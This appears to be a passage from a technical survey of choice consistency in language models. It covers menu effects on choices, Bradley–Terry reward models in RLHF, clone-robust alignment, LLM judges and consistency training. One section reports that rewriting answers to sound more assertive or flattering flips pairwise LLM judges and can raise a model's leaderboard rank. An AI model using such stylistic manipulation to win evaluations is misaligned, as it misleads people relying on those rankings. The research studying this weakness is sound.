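In severe content moderation cases, GPT-4o-mini occasionally refused to pick any mild action. PrefGraph's test for a single ranking counts this as a violation, but PrefGraph describes it as a hard constraint. If a post contains a credible threat and the only options are to approve it or issue a warning, refusing both may be the best response.

Bossert and Suzumura's approach does not cover this case because it assumes every menu contains at least one permitted option. The simplest fix is to treat refusal as an option on every menu. The model might then rank the options in this order, from best to worst: suspend, remove, hide, refuse, warn, approve. It would refuse when offered only "approve" and "warn", but would choose "hide" if that were added. Those choices satisfy contraction consistency.

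A refusal can violate the condition even when refusing is treated as an option. This would happen if the model picked "hide" from "approve", "warn" and "hide", but refused to choose between "warn" and "hide". Removing "approve" would have reversed its preference between hiding the post and refusing, although both were available each time.

Sometimes even that pattern is reasonable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a person who reads the government's newspaper when many papers are available, but stops reading newspapers when the government bans all except its own and one fairly friendly to it. The person could have read nothing both before and after the ban, so counting refusal as an option does not remove the violation. The person refuses in protest at how the menu came about. A model might similarly refuse if a list of only mild actions looked like an attempt to get a dangerous post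 approved.

Refusals might also explain an odd result in PrefGraph's moderation data. A single ranking fitted the model's choices in every combination of case and prompt for ambiguous and adversarial cases, but in only 60% of combinations for clear cases. If the clear cases included the most severe posts, refusals could account for some of the failures. PrefGraph does not report the number of refusals, so this is a guess.

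### Telling an error from a reasonable response

After ruling out noise and option order, the experimenter next writes down the best justification for the reversal and which way it should move the choice. The experimenter can then rerun the test with that justification removed.

| Possible excuse | Change to the experiment | Result that counts against the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's decision to offer the option is a clue | Tell the model that a random draw determined the menu | The reversal remains |
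| The wording of the option is a clue | Show all the options in every prompt, then say which ones the model may choose | The reversal remains |
| A norm forbids some choices | State the norm, then compare menus with the same permitted options | The choices differ |
| The answers on a scale change meaning | Rewrite them as complete statements | The shift remains |
| Every option is unacceptable | Add "none of these" to every menu | The choices still contradict each other |

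The idea of first showing all the options comes from the forum thread about the bets. A model normally starts each call with no memory of earlier menus, so every prompt has to include the full list.

If the reversal disappears, the excuse may still be wrong, because showing all the options every time also makes the prompts nearly identical, which could remove a reversal caused only by the extra text. A control option helps separate the two explanations. It should be about as long as the original addition and in the same place on the list, but have no bearing on the choice. The diner should switch to steak on learning that the restaurant serves frogs' legs, but not on learning that it serves toast. Jev does poorly by this standard, because unrelated labels moved its odds nearly as much as labels similar to the rival did.

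In the job applicant example, GPT-4o-mini's switch could be justified if a list without "reject" implies that the applicant has passed a first check. An experimenter could test this by adding a sentence to both prompts saying that nobody has screened the applicant yet and that the available actions were drawn at random. If the model still chose "phone screen" from two actions and "hold" from three, whatever their order, that reason would not justify the switch. Anyone who still thought the switch reasonable would have to give another reason and say how to test it.

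## Using pairwise scores to predict choices from a set, and ways to restore independence

A researcher can predict a choice from a long list by asking only about pairs and extrapolating, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. If each option's strength v is the exponential of its score, option i beats option j with probability vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ), which is Luce's formula for a set of two. To predict how often an option will be chosen from a set of ten, the researcher divides its strength by the sum of all ten strengths. The prediction is reliable only if Luce's condition holds, and pairwise choices alone can't confirm that it does.

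### A perfect fit and a wrong prediction

Suppose 60% of the people who ask a question want a detailed answer and 40% want a brief one. They can choose from one brief answer and two detailed answers that differ only in wording, and nobody cares which wording they get. Each detailed answer beats the brief one 60% of the time, and the two detailed answers each beat the other half the time. Strengths of 1.5 for each detailed answer and 1 for the brief one reproduce all three results exactly.

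| | Detailed 1 | Detailed 2 | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength fitted to the pairs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Predicted share of picks from all three | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Actual share | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The model predicts that people will pick the brief answer least often, but they pick it most often. More pairwise data wouldn't help, because a population that satisfied Luce's condition with these strengths would produce the same pairwise results. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general proof by Qin and colleagues that when people's preferences differ, researchers cannot infer the mix of preferences from pairwise choices and need rankings of at least three options.

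The error can be large. If we know only that the population fits some random utility model, the brief answer could get anywhere from 0% to 40% of the picks. It gets 40% if the same 40% of people prefer it to both detailed answers. It gets 0% if the 40% who prefer it to one detailed answer don't overlap with the 40% who prefer it to the other, because everyone then prefers at least one detailed answer to it.

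### Reward models

Developers use the Bradley–Terry model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models. People compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. The difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

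Xu and colleagues argue that this method can fail badly when people choose from more than two answers. If a developer fits Luce's formula to the actual shares in the table, the brief answer scores ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than either detailed one. Training then pushes the language model towards brief answers, although 60% of people would prefer either detailed answer to the brief one.

In their simulation, 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, and the original language model produces that kind 80% of the time. By their formula, when each menu has four answers, the popular kind makes up 66% of the answers on menus that contain both kinds. It gets only 60% of the picks from those menus, so the reward model scores it below the unpopular kind. When each menu has two answers, the popular kind makes up half of the answers on mixed menus and still gets 60% of the picks, so the reward model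 scores it higher. The trained language models consistently produced the popular kind when menus had two answers and the unpopular kind when menus were larger.

The researchers also tested a real reward model on the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. In place of human annotators, the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose between answers, 70% of the time as someone who wanted to learn more and 30% of the time as someone who wanted a concise answer. They trained a small reward model, built on Google's PaLM 2, on 800 of these choices.

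The reward model identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs when each choice was between a GPT-3.5 answer and a GPT-4 answer. Its accuracy fell below 50% when each choice included one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. A GPT-4 answer was still picked about 70% of the time, but those picks were split among three answers, so each was picked about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

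The experiment shows that a real reward model can fail in this way, but not how often it happens in practice. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say others gave similar results, and their simulated annotators were nearly indifferent between answers of the same kind. They also acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common approach, which trains the reward model on pairs.

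Some methods fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to make a language model's answers as varied as people's preferences, and treats the probability of each exact wording as that wording's strength in a comparison. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, 40% prefer another, and each has 10 possible wordings. The trained model then expresses the popular idea 60% of the time. If the second idea has 100 wordings instead, that share falls to 15/115, or 13%, because each extra wording adds to the second idea's total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways.

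### Later answers to the RLHF argument

Xu and colleagues left the design of better algorithms to others, but suggested converting choices from larger menus into pairs. Developers often do this with rankings, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Whether it helps depends on what the annotators record. If they rank all three answers in the example, 60% of them put each detailed answer above the brief one, and the reward model learns the right order. If they mark only their favourite, and the developer counts it as beating both of the others, the brief answer beats the first detailed answer 40 times for every 30 times it loses, and the reward model again learns the wrong order.

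Even when annotators see only pairs, near-duplicates in the dataset can distort the scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is vulnerable to this. The reason is that when people disagree in ways the Bradley–Terry model can't represent, the fitted scores follow each answer's average win rate against the other answers in the dataset. This is closely related to the Borda count. Suppose three answers have these win rates:

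| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 40% | 70% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| B | 60% | | 55% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| C | 30% | 45% | | 37.5% | 41.7% |

B has the highest average at first. Adding a copy of C, the worst answer, gives comparisons with C twice as much weight and puts A ahead, although 60% of people still prefer B to A. The annotators' choices may all be consistent, because the reversal comes from the rule that combines them.

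Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If C and its copy each count half in the example, the averages of A and B return to 55.0% and 57.5%. They prove that their method limits the effect of near-duplicates, and it did better than the standard method in a test on one prompt with language models as annotators. However, the developer needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two answers' vectors, and the quality of the weights depends on how good that measure is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites further work on reweighting by Hollender and Kraiczy, who also analyse robustness to clones.

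Another approach replaces the scores with a maximal lottery, which picks answers at random such that no other answer would beat the pick more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model trained by RLHF nearly always gave answer B when the only alternative was R, but nearly always gave R once G was added. The maximal lottery picked B almost every time in both cases.

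Under a maximal lottery, removing one option can change the odds between the others. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the lottery picks each a third of the time. If C is removed, it always picks A.

### Rankings of what a model prefers

Some studies ask a language model which of two tasks or outcomes it prefers and build a ranking from its answers. *Revealed Rationality* describes a dispute over how coherent these preferences are. It cites a 2025 finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues that found substantial incoherence.

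Even a perfectly coherent pairwise ranking predicts a model's top pick from a longer list only if the model also satisfies contraction consistency. Models may often come close to satisfying it, since a single ranking explained all of GPT-4o-mini's choices in most of PrefGraph's cases.

Predicting how often a model will pick each option is harder. Suppose it prefers a poetry task to each of ten coding tasks 60% of the time. Luce's formula predicts that it will pick poetry from all eleven 13% of the time (1.5/11.5). But if the model in effect decides between poetry and coding first, and then picks a coding task at random if it chose coding, it will pick poetry 60% of the time. The pairwise data are the same either way, so a researcher needs to test the prediction on at least some longer menus.

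The ranking can also depend on which items the researcher included. If a Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the choices well, adding several versions of one outcome could change the order of two others, as the copy of C did. A claim that a language model "prefers" A to B should therefore rest on direct comparisons of A and B, not only on their fitted scores.

### Judging by comparison or by score

Pairwise comparison also has weaknesses when language models act as judges. Tripathi and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families on answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for evaluating chat models. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only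 about 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

In a second test, both answers followed the same formatting instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. The prompt told the judges to consider only formatting and allowed them to declare a tie. The judges declared a tie in 2–7% of pairwise comparisons, but when they scored each answer separately, the two scores were equal in 85–93% of cases.

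A judge that gave every answer the same score would also never flip and always tie, so these two results alone don't show that separate scores are better. A third test gives more convincing evidence. Some answers were altered to break one or more of three formatting instructions and sound more assertive. Pairwise judges became much worse at recognising that the compliant answer was better, especially when the other broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores stayed about the same.

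A developer could exploit the weakness of pairwise judges to raise a model's rank on a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on pairwise judgments. Rankings based on scoring each answer separately changed less.

If a judge scores each answer without seeing the others and the highest score wins, removing one answer can't change another's score, so contraction consistency holds apart from ties and random variation. But the judge can't compare two good answers directly, so it may miss small differences between them.

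### Scoring each option separately

Scoring each label separately made Jev substantially less accurate. Rajput and colleagues replaced its choice from a list with a separate yes/no question about each label. Adding labels then hardly changed the scores, but the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's usual choice. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% for choosing from the list.

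Ties don't explain the gap, since they occurred in only 3.9% of calls, and counting every tie as correct still left the yes/no method at 78.5%, against 85.4%. A more likely reason is that two related labels can both deserve a "yes", and separate questions don't compare them to find the better fit. The researchers recommend choosing from the list when a user needs one answer, and yes/no questions when scores must be comparable across lists.

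InvariRank, a system for ranking recommendations described in *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), instead blocks comparisons between candidates inside the model. It puts a user's history and all the candidates in one prompt, but lets each candidate's tokens attend only to the history, the instructions and that candidate. It also numbers the tokens as if every candidate came directly after the history. Each score then depends only on that candidate and the shared text.

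The tests used lists of 25 films or books. The table shows the results for films with Llama 3.2 3B. Ranking quality (nDCG@10) is higher when relevant films are near the top, with a maximum of 1. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the last column can be calculated from tau.

| Method | Ranking quality | Kendall's tau after reordering the list | Pairs in the same order |
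|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.238 | 0.536 | 77% |
| Averaging over several orders | 0.245 | 0.689 | 84% |
| Picking the best candidate repeatedly | 0.246 | 0.771 | 89% |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary attention | 0.849 | 0.886 | 94% |
| InvariRank | 0.817 | 0.988 | 99% |

InvariRank was far more stable than ordinary fine-tuning, but its rankings were slightly worse. The drop in quality was larger for books with Mistral 7B, from 0.462 to 0.417. Bito and colleagues point out that blocking attention between candidates may discard useful comparisons.

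Blocking attention produced most of the stability. Alone, it gave a tau of 0.919, whereas the shared numbering alone gave 0.539 and much worse rankings. This supports the idea that models become unstable partly because candidates affect each other's representations.

The experiment changed the order of the candidates but didn't add or remove any. Independence still follows from the design, because a candidate's score can't depend on text its tokens can't access. The remaining instability may come from rounding in the calculations.

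Independent scores don't solve the clone problem. If a developer turned InvariRank's scores into choice probabilities with softmax, adding a second edition of a book would lower the probability of every other book on the list.

### Controlling the menu

Users of a closed model can control which options it chooses from, even though they can't change its attention. Rajput and colleagues advise comparing probabilities only within one list of options, resetting thresholds whenever the list changes, removing near-duplicates and never adding unrelated options.

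Using a fixed list keeps the other options' effect on the odds constant but doesn't remove it. That is enough for a bank sorting messages into categories, but a shopping agent can't keep a fixed list because its products change daily. Removing near-duplicates also requires deciding which options are near-duplicates, and two watches that differ only in colour may be interchangeable to one customer but not to another.

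Averaging over different orders of the options removes much of the position bias, but not all of it. In the table for film rankings, two averaged rankings still disagreed on about 16% of pairs. Averaging also needs several calls, and it doesn't remove the effect of which options are in the set.

A tournament replaces one choice from a list with many pairwise choices. Testing every pair among ten options takes 45 comparisons, or 90 calls if each pair appears in both orders. For 100 options, testing every pair in both orders takes 9,900 calls. A knockout takes 99 comparisons for 100 options, and if the pairwise choices are stable and transitive, the same option wins however the options are paired.

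If the pairwise choices form a cycle, the tournament draw can decide the winner. When a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the option that sits out the first match always wins. Comparing every pair and ranking the options by average win rate avoids this, but adding an option can then change the result, as it did with A and B. A tournament also does not correct the judge's preference for assertive or wordy answers.

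### Training for consistency

*Revealed Rationality* proposes training a model directly to satisfy the axioms of rational choice. The developer generates artificial choice problems, records the model's answers and penalises contradictions. This requires no human labels, because the answers are compared only with each other.

One penalty is for inconsistent probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, then by its estimates a bet that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 50 cents. Buying both at those prices costs $1.10 and pays exactly $1.00 whether or not it rains. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss that such bets can produce, relative to their total size.

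A second penalty, for budget choices, is 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index. The third is for investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events, and it depends on whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all the choices. The developer would also describe the same problem in different words, so that contradictory answers to the different versions are penalized too.

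The proposal hasn't been tested, since the paper trains no model. None of its three penalties uses a list of separate options, so a model could satisfy all of them and still switch from "phone screen" to "hold" when "reject" is added. A developer could add a penalty for any shift in odds when the menu changes, but this would also discourage reasonable shifts, such as those caused by clones or an option that carries information.

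Consistency doesn't determine what a model should choose. A shopping agent that always buys the most expensive product satisfies contraction consistency on every menu, and so does one that always buys the first product alphabetically, so neither would incur a penalty for inconsistency. *Revealed Rationality* acknowledges this and recommends using its penalties only alongside other training signals.

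Kev-4B shows the same problem in a real system. Its odds were almost independent of the list, but it lost more accuracy than Jev on long lists. Independence keeps a wrong label's score from changing with the list, but that score may already be too high. Rajput and colleagues therefore propose judging any future remedy for Jev by both how much it reduces the odds shift and how much it lowers accuracy.
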